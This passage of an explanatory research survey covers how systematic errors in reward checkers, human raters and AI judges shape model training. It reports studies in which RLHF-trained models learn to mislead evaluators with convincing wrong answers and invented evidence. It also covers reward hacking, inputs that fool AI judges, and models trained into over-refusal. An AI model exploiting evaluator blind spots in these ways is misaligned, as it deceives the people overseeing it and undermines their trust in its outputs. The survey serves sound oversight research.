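Some systematic false positives do not lead to a plateau or collapse. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied the tests that come with MBPP, a collection of short Python exercises. Each exercise has only about three tests, so some wrong programs pass every time. A later project added about 105 tests per exercise.

Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on 250 exercises, checking answers with the original tests in one set of runs and the extra tests in another. Each set had five runs of 400 updates, with no KL penalty. Training reward was 8.37 points higher with the original tests. On new problems, scored with the extra tests, the models trained on the original tests scored only 0.20 points lower than those trained on the extra tests, with an upper limit of 0.75 points at 95% confidence.

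About half of the apparent false positives came from wrong programs. Most of the others came from faults in the extra tests, such as rejecting correct code or using invalid inputs. Zhang checked all 2,821 cases, and the estimated share from wrong programs fell from 69% to 48% as the checks became stricter.

The share of rewarded responses that were wrong programs barely changed during training, from 14.5% in the first quarter to 15.2% in the last. The untrained model already produced the same kinds of wrong output, so training with the original tests failed to correct existing mistakes rather than introducing new ones.

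Part of the reason is that GRPO gives a correct program and a wrong one the same advantage if both pass, so nothing favors the wrong one. Some groups did push the model in the wrong direction, because in 12% of the groups where at least one program passed, every passing program was wrong. But each exercise's tests have their own gaps. A mistake that passes one set of tests usually doesn't help with another, whereas a word like "Certainly" works on every problem.

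The experiment can't rule out a modest loss. Training improved the models by only about 2 points on average, so a loss of 0.75 points would be more than a third of the gain. Two other small models gave similar results, but Zhang makes no claim about larger models or longer runs. A more capable model might find weaknesses that a model with 1.5 billion parameters can't.

### Can training teach a model to fool people?

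Human evaluators also have predictable weaknesses. They may approve an answer because it sounds confident, is long, or agrees with them. Researchers call a model sycophantic if it tells people what they want to hear. If evaluators reward a model for agreeing with a person who is wrong, their approval is a false positive that the model can exploit.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) tested whether ordinary preference training makes wrong answers more convincing. Models answered questions about long stories and argued for their answers, and in a separate task they wrote programs. People had three minutes to judge each answer or ten minutes to judge each program, and earned more for correct judgments.

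The table shows how often people accepted a wrong response, and it includes only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and reward used in training | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model trained for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, reward for passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

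People's overall approval rate rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the models became barely more accurate. On stories, the trained models gave more consistent arguments and more believable invented evidence. Their wrong programs were harder to read and often passed all the tests people wrote. People did not seem to be trying less hard, since they spent slightly longer on the trained models' programs and wrote slightly more tests. When the researchers rewarded actual correctness instead, accuracy improved and the models misled people far less often.

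Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems with the original paper's training setup. The code cut the stories so short that, in 86% to 89% of cases, the model couldn't have worked out the answer. The reward model didn't see the story, so it could judge only how plausible an argument sounded. Truncation was milder in the programming task, where the code cut short about a third of the problem descriptions.

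Chandna and colleagues repeated the story experiment with the general reward model, this time giving both models the full text. They also switched to a newer language model and asked it to reason before answering. Accuracy rose above 70% instead of falling. When they shortened the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as reward rose. The original effect therefore depended on more than the missing text. They did not repeat the tests with human evaluators, in the other story setting or in the programming experiment.

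In a reply published with the critique, Wen's team argued that many developers shorten text to save computing power, and that withholding the story imitates people who don't have time to read it. The second point is reasonable, because evaluators often can't check everything. But it means the story experiments are evidence only about training with evaluators who can't see whether an answer is correct, not about preference training in general. Like the raters in the earlier medical example who noticed only the writing, these evaluators produce labels that can't teach a model to be accurate.

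Evidence on sycophancy has a similar limitation. Wen and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment by Sharma and colleagues in which training for helpfulness made a model more sycophantic, but in the part with human participants, the researchers explicitly told the model to deceive them. Chandna and colleagues think it is clear that optimizing for human approval can reward misleading people, and they write that this has already happened in deployed products that learned from users' reactions. But they question how much it happens when developers train on judgments from hired annotators.

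### What do strong models learn from weaker supervisors?

People may eventually have to supervise AI systems more capable than they are. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) imitated this by training strong models on labels from weaker ones. It tested whether a strong model would copy its weak supervisor's mistakes or do better than the supervisor.

One experiment compared random and systematic mistakes directly. The researchers reversed enough correct labels to match the weak model's error rate exactly. In one version, they chose the labels at random. In others, they chose the labels that a strong model trained on correct answers was least sure about, or those it got right most confidently. The results varied widely even though every set of labels was equally accurate.

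When the labels contained random mistakes, the strong model often kept improving throughout training. It learned the pattern in the correct labels but not the mistakes, which had none. When the labels contained the weak model's real mistakes, the strong model often improved at first and then got worse as it began to reproduce them. The weak model's errors depended on the kind of example, so a stronger model could learn to predict them.

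Early in training, then, a strong model can outperform a supervisor that makes systematic mistakes. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) reaches a compatible conclusion from theory and experiments with language models and smaller networks. It derives limits on the strong model's accuracy and calibration that depend on the weak model's quality and the training objective. It recommends an accurate, well-calibrated weak supervisor and warns that training the strong model for too long makes it overfit to the supervisor's labels.

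It is hard to know when to stop training. Developers usually stop when performance on held-out examples no longer improves. But if the same supervisor labelled those examples, they contain the same kinds of mistake, so a model learning the mistakes will still appear to improve.

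## Can random and systematic errors be told apart?

Random and systematic errors can produce the same accuracy, and often the same level of agreement between evaluators. To tell them apart, a developer has to ask the evaluator some questions more than once, compare some of its verdicts with trusted answers, and look at which cases it gets wrong.

### Two evaluators with the same accuracy

Suppose two evaluators judge whether programs are correct, and each is right 75% of the time. One is careless and has a one-in-four chance of misjudging any program. The other always misjudges programs that handle dates, which make up a quarter of the total, and is always right about the rest.

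| Test | Careless evaluator | Evaluator with a blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy against an answer key | 75% | 75% |
| Same verdict when asked twice | 62.5% | 100% |
| Accuracy of the majority of 5 verdicts | 90% | 75% |
| Accuracy of the majority of 25 verdicts | 99.7% | 75% |
| Error rate on programs that handle dates | 25% | 100% |
| Error rate on other programs | 25% | 0% |

Agreement between different evaluators is much less informative than repeated judgments by the same evaluator. The agreement rate is 62.5% for two careless evaluators, for a careless evaluator and one with a blind spot, and for two evaluators with unrelated blind spots, so low agreement doesn't show that errors are random. Two evaluators with the same blind spot agree on every program, so high agreement doesn't show that errors are rare.

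An answer key reveals the blind spot only if the developer sorts the mistakes by the right property. If long and short programs handle dates equally often, sorting by length would show a 25% error rate in both groups. The developer can avoid guessing the property by using the key to find each evaluator's mistakes and then asking about those programs again. The careless evaluator repeats a quarter of its mistakes, while the one with the blind spot repeats all of them.

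Real evaluators usually make both random and systematic errors. An evaluator that always misjudges 15% of programs, and misjudges the rest 12% of the time, also has an accuracy of 75%. If it judges the same program twice, it gives the same verdict 82% of the time.

Asking a judge the same question again can also make a random error look systematic. People may remember their previous answer and repeat it, and an AI judge with its sampling randomness turned off gives nearly the same output every time, even when its mistakes follow no pattern across cases. To find out whether a mistake is systematic, the developer needs new cases that share the property suspected of causing it.

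### Is the inconsistency in human ratings random?

In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for people who had rated nearly identical content more than once on a 100-point scale. They counted a pair of ratings as inconsistent if the two differed by at least 15 points. In PRISM, a dataset of ratings of chatbot responses, 20% of 683 pairs were inconsistent. One person saw a chatbot answer "Hello" with the same standard greeting three times and rated it 10, 50 and 100.

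In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is, 36% of 673 paired ratings were inconsistent. That figure overstates how inconsistent the raters were, because the researchers judged that four of the seven prompt pairs differed in harmfulness. On the three pairs they considered equivalent, 17% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points.

The less consistent half of the PluriHarms raters also scored prompts as less harmful than the more consistent half did, by 13 points on average. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority harm verdict for 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that the inconsistency is not symmetric noise around a shared opinion.

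The measured differences don't establish that the consistent raters are right. Carelessness alone can lower ratings on a scale with fixed ends. If a prompt deserves an 80 and a rater picks a number at random a quarter of the time, the random picks average 50 and the rater's average falls to 72.5. A rater who gives 100 to every alarming prompt looks perfectly consistent, even if some deserve less. Removing the same number of raters at random would also reverse some close majorities, so chance could account for part of the 18.6%.

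The reasons raters contradict themselves are more open to dispute. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 44 cases in which a PRISM rater gave conflicting scores to identical content. They attributed 25 to raters having no real opinion and 14 to raters forming one on the spot, but they inferred this from the content and scores, not from the raters' own accounts.

They also acknowledge that consistency checks can't detect a rater who misreads the criterion the same way every time, for example by taking "helpful" to mean "informative". That rater passes every repetition test, as does the evaluator with a blind spot. It is not yet known whether removing inconsistent raters improves a reward model.

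### Could working conditions bias the labels?

In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) hypothesize that raters' judgments might also shift with stress or fatigue, and they set out a plan for testing it. In their model, a reward model learns a preference averaged over the states raters were in when they labelled.

Suppose rested raters prefer a soothing answer to a more accurate one 40% of the time, and strained raters prefer it 70% of the time. If 60% of the labels come from strained raters, the soothing answer wins 58% of comparisons. Collecting more labels under the same conditions doesn't correct this, even if the raters work independently, as with the two medical answers earlier. If the effects of stress were instead independent and centered on a stable preference, they would tend to average out, like ordinary noise.

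The hypothesis is hard to test with public data. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that preference datasets often include timestamps but don't reliably identify raters, and usually lack records of workload, breaks or earlier tasks. Most public evidence of psychological strain concerns content moderation, and much less concerns ranking chatbot responses. A company with internal records could give raters the same comparisons early and late in a shift and see whether their choices shifted in the same direction.

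### Why nine judges can be worth two

Averaging reduces errors only to the extent that evaluators make different ones. If k judges have similar error rates, and the average correlation between the errors of any two is φ, their combined vote is worth about

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent votes. Nine careless evaluators have φ = 0 and provide nine votes. Nine evaluators with the same blind spot have φ = 1 and provide one.

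*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured this for nine models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, from seven developers. Each model judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither. For each of the 1,000 items, the most common answer from 100 people counted as correct. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges provided 2.18 effective votes. At that correlation, adding more judges could not raise the total above about 2.6.

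The nine-judge panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. If the judges had made the same kinds of error independently, the panel would have been right about 94% of the time. Even when all nine agreed, as they did on 319 items, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges.

Some of these "errors" may be reasonable answers to ambiguous questions. But the judges also provided only about two effective votes on RewardBench, where the correct answers are more definite. The panel scored 92.7% there, while the best single judge scored 95.5%. Choosing models from different companies didn't prevent correlated errors, since the most strongly correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.46.

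Reward models have the same difficulty. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues concluded in *Helping or Herding?* (2024) that ensembles of reward models reduce but do not eliminate reward hacking, in which a policy exploits mistakes in its reward. Coste and colleagues prevented overoptimization by penalizing responses on which five reward models disagreed. That penalty can't help when all five overrate the same response, because they agree.

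### Choosing between research proposals

On hard tasks, even the trusted answers can be uncertain. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models, given two AI safety research proposals, could identify the one that experienced researchers preferred. At first, the researchers agreed with each other only 53% of the time, barely better than guessing.

Baig and colleagues then had researchers discuss their disagreements in pairs and revise their scores. Agreement reached 68% among judgments the researchers were strongly confident in. Some disagreements had come from misreading a proposal, which discussion could correct. Others reflected real differences over which techniques would work. Discussion can also lead two people to share a mistake, so Baig and colleagues compared each label with the scores of researchers who had not joined that discussion. They kept 92 pairs with a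 clear difference in score for the final benchmark, and estimated agreement on these was 77%.

The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, chose the preferred proposal 60% of the time. The worst scored about 41%, which is compatible with guessing because the margin of error with so few pairs is about 10 points. The other models also scored within the range that guessing could produce, including Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol, which were among the strongest on general benchmarks for AI agents.

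Fable 5's 60% average may combine above-chance accuracy on some pairs with below-chance accuracy on others. It scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions. If that figure comes from the same setup as the 60%, its accuracy on the other 18 pairs, whose proposals answered the same question, was only about 23%. Eighteen pairs is a small sample, but Baig and colleagues found a bias that would explain the result: models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question, despite instructions not to. Removing the question from the prompt raised the models' accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 percentage points.

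The models also favored proposals based on their position in a pair. Swapping the order changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Averaging over both orders evens this out but does not correct for the emphasis on the question.

### Which labels do noise filters discard?

Noise filters look for wrong labels without an answer key, usually by flagging labels that fit poorly with the predictions of the model being trained. In Zhang and colleagues' collaborative reward modeling, two reward models train side by side. Each selects the pairs whose labels best fit its own predictions, and the other trains on that selection. The method discards 20% to 30% of the pairs in each batch.

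This method works well against random flips. With 40% of the labels in HH-RLHF flipped, it reached 74.4% on RewardBench, compared with 64.4% for a standard reward model. Of the 40% of pairs that fitted worst under Zhang and colleagues' method, 83% had flipped labels. Discarding that group would remove most of the flips, but also about 11% of the correct labels.

A second model matters because a single reward model that filtered its own data tended to keep labels that confirmed its existing mistakes, and so scored only 67.6%. But the second model does not help with mistakes that both models learned from the same raters.

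Suppose 70 of 100 labels favor a well-written but wrong answer, and the other 30 come from raters who noticed the error. A reward model trained on these labels will give the wrong answer a 70% chance of being preferred. Its loss is then 0.36 on each wrong label and 1.20 on each correct one. If a filter is applied only to these labels and discards the 30% with the highest loss, it removes every correct label. The remaining labels all favor the wrong answer, so further training can increase that answer's reward advantage, initially a modest 0.85, without limit. In a mixed dataset, which labels the filter removes also depends on the losses on the other labels.

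*RE-PO* (2025) describes a method that reweights labels instead of discarding them. It uses the model's current prediction and the rater's estimated reliability to estimate the probability w that each label is correct. The loss then gives weight w to the recorded label and 1 − w to the reversed one. The method updates each rater's estimated reliability to the average w of their labels. It improved win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a test of open-ended responses, by up to 7.0%.

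It could also penalize a correct minority. A rater might always choose the accurate answer in comparisons like the one above, where the model gives that choice a 30% chance. If the rater's estimated reliability starts at 80%, Bayes' rule gives each label a 63% chance of being correct. The reliability estimate then falls to 63%, and two more rounds reduce it to 42% and then 24%, even if the model's predictions stay the same. By then, training would favor the opposite of every choice this rater made. The estimate would fall less for a rater who also labelled many uncontroversial pairs.

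*RE-PO* proves that the method recovers each rater's true reliability under ideal conditions, including a perfectly calibrated model. Shared errors violate that condition. Kohli found a related problem with Dawid–Skene, an older method that infers judges' error rates from their votes alone. Dawid–Skene scored 70.7% on the sentence task, slightly worse than a simple majority vote.

Filters are safest when a developer has some trusted labels to check them against. Zhang and colleagues suggest having experts or a stronger model relabel a random 5% of the data to estimate the noise rate. The developer could use the same sample to check whether a filter discards correct labels more often on some topics than on others.

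### Measuring errors while the model trains

A checker's error rates before training are measured on the starting policy's responses, but training will soon change those responses. Random errors have constant false-positive and false-negative rates, so a clear change in either rate during training suggests systematic error. Stable rates are weaker evidence of random error, because the policy may never learn to exploit a systematic flaw.

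Developers need to measure the two rates separately, since the checker's overall accuracy changes with the policy even when the checker doesn't. Suppose 10 of a policy's 100 responses are correct.

- A checker that fails 20% of correct responses, but no wrong ones, makes 2 mistakes. All 8 responses that it rewards are correct.
- A checker that passes 20% of wrong responses, but fails no correct ones, makes 18 mistakes. Of the 28 responses that it rewards, 18 are wrong.

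Suppose a strict checker's only error is rejecting 20% of correct responses, and a lenient checker's only error is accepting 20% of incorrect ones. Both have a Youden's J of 0.8. Once the policy gets 90 of 100 responses right, the strict checker makes 18 mistakes and the lenient one makes 2, though neither checker's error rates have changed.

Egashira and colleagues measured both rates at every update by running the flawed and accurate checkers on the 256 responses the policy had just written for training, so they needed no extra responses. Gupta and Joshi recommend reporting both rates on the policy's own outputs, at least at the start and end of training, along with an accurate measure of performance.

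One study in the survey shows why a single early measurement isn't enough. While a policy was being trained on medical questions, a weak AI judge began to credit it with meeting more of the grading criteria. The share of these new credits that were wrong rose from 39% to 65%. A stronger judge showed no such trend.

When trusted verdicts are expensive, a developer can check a sample. About 200 wrong responses would usually be enough to distinguish a false-positive rate of 5% from one of 15%. Rare flaws are harder to find. If a flaw affects 1% of responses, a random sample of 100 has a 37% chance of missing it. The policy may then learn to exploit the flaw before the developer finds it.

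### How much does a trusted checker help?

Egashira and colleagues also tested whether occasional updates with an accurate checker could fix training with a flawed one. For flaws that had caused a plateau, using the accurate checker once every 10 updates was mostly enough to keep learning from stalling, though it was slower than with accurate rewards throughout. For a flaw that had caused a collapse, the same schedule only slowed the decline. Preventing the collapse took an accurate update every 2 steps.

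The difference probably depends on what the flawed checker does between the accurate updates. Once a harmless trigger appears in every response, the flawed checker passes everything, so its updates have no effect and the accurate ones can steadily improve the model. When the trigger comes with bad reasoning, the flawed updates first push the model away from correct answers. By the time they stop having an effect, the model may write too few correct answers for the accurate checker to reinforce.

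In most cases, the accurate checker did not remove the trigger. The policy learned to combine the trigger with correct reasoning, and the flawed checker's false-positive rate still rose to 100%. This is harmless if the trigger is a word like "Certainly", but not if it is a habit the accurate checker doesn't penalize, such as flattery.

Fixing the flawed checker directly also has limits. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which researchers retrained AI judges to reject inputs known to fool them. This prevented all eight collapses caused by false positives, but a new search found other inputs that fooled the retrained judges 9% to 31% of the time.

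Trusted verdicts also take a lot of time when people have to provide them. With 500 updates of 256 responses each, an accurate update every 10 steps requires 12,800 verdicts. At ten minutes per verdict, that is more than 2,100 hours of work, and an accurate update every 2 steps would take five times as long. Choosing carefully what to check may reduce the work. In another study from the survey, where a model trained on its own majority answers, true labels for 20% of the problems prevented collapse when the researchers targeted particular problems, but not when they chose them at random.

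## Can noise serve as a safety buffer?

Developers rarely know exactly where their evaluators go wrong. Random mistakes in the oversight signal weaken training, and if the signal also has a flaw that would teach a strongly trained model bad behavior, weaker training might do less damage. Random mistakes could therefore act as a safety buffer, limiting the harm from a flaw that nobody has found.

### The best case for a buffer

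A buffer helps most when training would otherwise go too far. Suppose a reward model is reliable for small changes to the policy but not for large ones, so that moving a distance d from the starting policy changes true quality by 2d − d². Here d is proportional to the square root of the KL divergence. Quality peaks at d = 1 and drops below its starting level beyond d = 2. If reward differences are small and noise only shrinks them, a 20% flip rate cuts the distance by 40%.

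| Distance, accurate labels | Change in quality | Distance, 20% flipped | Change in quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | −1.25 | 1.5 | +0.75 |
| 1.5 | +0.75 | 0.9 | +0.99 |
| 1.0 | +1.00 | 0.6 | +0.84 |
| 0.5 | +0.75 | 0.3 | +0.51 |

Noise prevents the first run from failing and improves the second, but it reduces the gain in the other two. A developer who doesn't know which row applies can't tell whether the noise is helping. The table also leaves out the scoring errors that flipped labels add in a finite dataset, and these errors can push a policy further from its starting point.

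The buffer's other attraction is that it keeps the model close to one that developers have already tested. If the starting policy shows some bad behaviour with probability p, a policy at KL divergence K from it can show that behaviour with probability at most q, where q is the larger solution of

q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p)) = K.

In the earlier example with two answers, flipping 20% of the labels reduced the divergence from 0.63 to 0.35. For a behaviour that starts at 0.1%, this lowers the limit on its frequency from about 15% to about 10%, which is still nearly a hundred times the starting rate.

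There is little direct evidence that noise is beneficial. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) tested versions of DPO that use judgments about which of two preferences is stronger. Label noise slightly raised one version's accuracy on test pairs, perhaps because it reduced overfitting to weak preferences. But the same model's win rate fell as noise increased, meaning its responses got worse.

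### A buffer also protects the starting policy's faults

Staying close to the starting policy is safe only if that policy is acceptable, and developers often use preference training to fix one that isn't. Suppose that in the same example, answer A refuses a dangerous request and answer B complies with it. The starting policy complies half the time. Training on accurate labels reduces that rate to 1.2%, while training with 20% of labels flipped reduces it only to 11%. The policy trained on noisy labels is more conservative in that it stays closer to the starting policy, but it is about nine times as likely to comply with the dangerous request as the one trained on accurate labels.

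Experiments on safety training support the same conclusion. In *Revisiting Robustness for LLM Safety Alignment via Selective Geometry Control*, Yang, Tao and colleagues (2026) flipped up to 40% of the labels in a safety dataset and evaluated the trained models on clean data. As the flip rate rose, performance deteriorated markedly with ordinary DPO and less with methods designed for noisy labels.

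Yang and colleagues also found that safety depends heavily on a small part of the network. They looked for the neurons most closely aligned with an internal signal that separates safe from unsafe responses. Disturbing fewer than 0.5% of the neurons accounted for over 80% of the worst-case increase in the training loss. A model could therefore lose much of its safety training even if its weights change little overall.

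In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) started with versions of three open models whose safety guardrails had been removed. Their method trains in three stages, from easy pairs to hard ones, and each stage uses the previous stage's model as its new reference policy, so the KL penalty stops pulling the model back towards the unsafe original. Compared with standard DPO, the method lowered the rate of harmful responses to unfamiliar kinds of prompt by 13.6 percentage points and the success rate of five jailbreak attacks by 16.5 points. These improvements can't all be attributed to the new reference policies, because the method also changed the order of the training examples.

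Before training, Kumar and colleagues cleaned two public datasets, using GPT-4o-mini to judge whether each response was safe. In PKU-SafeRLHF, 82.2% of the preferred responses were unsafe, because the label marks only the safer of two responses and both can be harmful. In HH-RLHF, 87.2% of the rejected responses were safe, because raters had often rejected a response for being less helpful. A comparison between two harmful responses can still show which is worse, so the researchers go too far in describing the PKU labels as effectively inverted. But training on such a pair can make a harmful response more likely.

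Tools that look for random errors can miss this problem. The error-detection tool mentioned earlier flagged only 1.4% of PKU-SafeRLHF, but the dataset's labels can be consistent and still be a poor guide to which responses a model should give.

Noise is also unlikely to explain why some models refuse too much. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, trace over-refusal to harmless cues in the harmful requests that developers use for safety training. If many of those requests contain the word "kill", a model might learn to refuse to explain how to kill a frozen computer program. This systematic error can arise even if every label is correct. Randomly flipped labels would tend to weaken the effect of the training, so a model that rarely refused beforehand would change less.

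### Weaker training is not selective

Random noise shrinks the rewards for useful and harmful behavior alike. Suppose a reward model trained on clean preference labels would give accuracy a weight of 0.4 and flattery a weight of 0.2. Randomly flipping 20% of the labels reduces these weights to about 0.24 and 0.12, so flattery still counts half as much as accuracy. The policy learns less of both, just as it would with a larger KL penalty β.

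Noise can make a model less safe, because it shrinks large reward differences proportionally more than small ones. If raters have mild preferences about style and strong ones about serious harm, noise weakens the preferences about harm most.

The restraint may not last either. Rad and colleagues showed that random checker errors only delay a policy trained without a KL penalty. A fixed penalty can hold the policy back permanently, but developers choose both the size of the penalty and the length of training, usually by looking at results. If a run has barely improved, they have a reason to train for longer or lower the penalty, and either change can unintentionally remove the buffer.

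### When unreliable comparisons meet a flawed starting policy

*Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision* (Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt, 2025) tested what happens when the starting policy and the comparisons are both unreliable. In most experiments, a small language model wrote example answers for a larger one to imitate, and a classifier built from the same small model then compared the larger model's responses. The tasks were grade-school math, database queries, and a mixture of ordinary instructions and unsafe requests.

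After imitating the examples, the larger model outperformed its supervisor but also learned some of the supervisor's mistakes. It did much worse than the same model trained on correct examples. DPO was meant to close that gap but produced little or no improvement. In mathematics, when a 2-billion-parameter model supervised a 7-billion-parameter model, accuracy fell from 35.9% after one round of DPO to 34.1% after four.

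Ye and colleagues then varied β and the quality of the comparisons. With perfect comparisons, a smaller β gave better results because the model needed to change a lot to correct its mistakes. With unreliable comparisons, a small β made the model worse, and only a suitably large one produced any gain. But that large β also kept the model near its starting policy, which preserved the errors it had learned from bad examples.

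These results are evidence against relying on noise for protection. If the unreliable comparisons alone had restrained the model, a small β should have done little harm, but the researchers had to add restraint deliberately. They expect errors of this kind to be mostly systematic, so the experiment doesn't show that randomly flipped comparisons would have done the same damage.

Their alternative, iterative label refinement, uses the comparisons to repair the example answers:

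1. Split the examples in half and train a separate model on each half.
2. Have each model write new answers to the questions in the other half.
3. Ask the unreliable supervisor to compare each new answer with the existing one.
4. Replace up to 15% of the answers, starting with those where the supervisor most confidently prefers the new one.
5. Train a new model on the revised examples, starting again from the pretrained model.

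In the same mathematics experiment, accuracy rose from 36.5% after one round to 38.5% after three, then fell to 37.9%. After one round, the refined models had already moved further from the original fine-tuned model, measured by KL divergence, than the DPO models had. This large departure was safe because it came from better examples. The supervisor's comparisons were still essential, since replacing answers without them made the models worse.

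Ye and colleagues also recruited people to write 1,000 answers, with one to two minutes for each, and to compare responses within a minute. Refinement again beat DPO. DPO improved quickly and then levelled off with a small β, and improved slowly with a large one. The pattern resembled the simulations with accurate comparisons, so people may have found these responses fairly easy to compare even when rushed. All the experiments used DPO, and the results may differ for training with a separate reward model.

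### Caution that developers choose

Label smoothing deliberately imitates the restraining effect of random flips. In conservative DPO, which Eric Mitchell proposed in 2023, the developer assumes a flip rate ε and trains on a mixture of each label and its opposite:

loss = (1 − ε) × L(chosen over rejected) + ε × L(rejected over chosen),

where L is the ordinary DPO loss. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues show that the size of the correction from each label becomes

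(probability the model gives the opposite label) − ε.

With ε = 0.1, the correction shrinks to zero when the model is 90% confident in the label. Above 90%, the correction reverses and lowers the model's confidence. The preference therefore stops growing at log(0.9/0.1) = 2.20, whereas ordinary DPO would keep strengthening a preference that every label supports.

The conservative DPO loss equals the average loss from randomly flipping clean labels at rate ε. It therefore provides the same restraint without discarding information or adding random errors, so a developer who wants the buffer has no reason to get it from careless raters.

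Conservative DPO doesn't correct existing label noise. If all raters would prefer A but 20% of labels are flipped, ordinary DPO settles at 80% confidence in A. Smoothing with ε = 0.2 lowers that to 68%. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Large Language Models via Preference Re-ranking* (2025) adapts the idea by using reward scores to set the amount of smoothing, so that the training target reflects how strongly the scores support each preference.

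A larger β limits every departure from the starting policy, so it preserved errors in the refinement experiments. Early stopping instead prevents the model from learning whatever it would have learned later. Kumar and colleagues trained one of their three models for four passes per stage instead of five because the longer run slightly degraded quality. Zhu and Kang, in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, stopped training on random answers after two passes instead of three because pilot runs had collapsed. Both decisions required independent evidence that the model was getting worse, which the training reward may not provide.

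Penalties for uncertain rewards are more selective. The earlier experiments with groups of reward models lowered a response's reward when the models disagreed about it. *Robust Preference Optimization* (2024) trains the policy to do well under the least favorable of several plausible reward models, which is equivalent to adding another KL penalty to the training objective. The method performed about as well as earlier direct methods on unbiased preference data and significantly better on biased data. It can help only if at least one of the plausible reward models does not share the bias.

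Quantilization, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, limits how much more likely any response can become. The system picks at random from the top-scoring fraction q of the responses the starting policy would produce, instead of choosing the highest-scoring one. With q = 10%, no response can become more than ten times as likely as before, however wrong the scores are. A behaviour that starts at 0.1% therefore can't exceed 1%.

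This quantilizer has a KL divergence of log 10, or 2.30. A policy trained another way could have the same divergence and show the bad behaviour 43% of the time, because KL limits only the average change, while quantilization caps the increase in each response's probability. Quantilization still depends on a good starting policy, because a tenfold cap would let a behaviour that starts at 10% rise to 100%.

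| Source of restraint | What it holds back | Who sets the amount |
|---|---|---|
| Accidental random noise | All learned preferences, large ones most | Nobody; it depends on the evaluators' mistakes |
| Conservative DPO | Preferences stronger than log((1 − ε)/ε) | The developer, through the assumed flip rate |
| Larger β | All movement from the starting policy | The developer |
| Early stopping | Whatever the model would learn later | The developer, using held-out tests |
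| Uncertainty penalty | Responses that reward models score differently | The developer sets its strength; disagreement decides where it applies |
| Quantilization | Any response becoming more than 1/q times as likely | The developer |

### Corrections that remove the buffer

Some researchers treat the shrinkage as a defect and divide it out. Robust DPO, the method that Ray Chowdhury and colleagues propose, replaces the plus sign in the conservative loss with a minus sign and rescales the result:

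loss = [(1 − ε) × L(chosen over rejected) − ε × L(rejected over chosen)] / (1 − 2ε).

For ε = 0.2, the two weights are 1.33 and −0.33. Averaged over random flips, the weighted loss equals the loss on the original labels, so the learned preferences return to full size. The weighting also removes the ceiling on unanimous preferences, along with any protection the ceiling gave.

In their movie-review experiment, Ray Chowdhury and colleagues flipped 40% of the labels and measured how positive the trained model's reviews were. Robust DPO scored 0.99, the same as ordinary DPO with clean labels. On the noisy labels, ordinary DPO scored 0.88 and conservative DPO scored 0.83. In this task, the shrinkage only held back useful training.

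The price of the correction is variance. If m is the model's current preference for the better response, the corrected loss on a single label has variance

m² × ε(1 − ε) / (1 − 2ε)².

The factor multiplying m² is 0.44 at a flip rate of 20%, 6 at 40% and about 25 at 45%, and it grows without limit as ε approaches one half. Leaving out the division by 1 − 2ε keeps the variance bounded, but it shrinks the useful signal and the noise by the same proportion, so the signal is no easier to detect.

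Robust DPO also makes the correction from every label, including wrong ones, larger than in ordinary DPO by ε/(1 − 2ε), which is 0.33 at a flip rate of 20%. The correction never falls below that amount. In a large dataset, opposing labels on similar pairs cancel out. But if a flexible model memorizes a single wrong label, it can keep lowering its loss by strengthening that preference indefinitely.

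For checkers, El Mansouri and colleagues make a similar correction:

corrected reward = (observed reward − false-positive rate) / J.

If a checker passes 90% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones, the method changes the reward for a pass to 1.14 and for a fail to −0.29. On average, correct answers then earn 1 and wrong answers earn 0, as they would with a perfect checker. Ordinary GRPO would cancel this rescaling when it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, so the method either skips that division or divides by an estimate of the true standard deviation instead.

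When the errors were artificial and random, the correction recovered some of the lost accuracy. At J = 0.5, Qwen3-0.6B rose from 65.9% to 70.6% on grade-school problems, compared with 74.3% for accurate rewards. At J = 0.3, Qwen3-4B rose from 24.9% to 31.6% on competition problems, compared with 52.2% for accurate rewards. In some runs, Llama-3.2-1B did better with corrected noisy rewards than with accurate ones, which the researchers suggest may be a regularizing effect. Each result comes from a single random seed.

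In practice, developers have to estimate the error rates. According to the paper's bound, estimating J to within 20% with 95% confidence takes about 450 correct and 450 wrong answers when J is 0.7, but about 22,000 of each when J is 0.1. El Mansouri and colleagues set aside a fifth of their training problems to estimate the rates, and made wrong answers by changing numbers or adding bugs. With estimated rates, the correction raised accuracy by up to 6.7 points in mathematics and 1.5 in programming. A policy's own mistakes may be harder to detect than these artificial ones, which would make the estimated false-positive rate too low.

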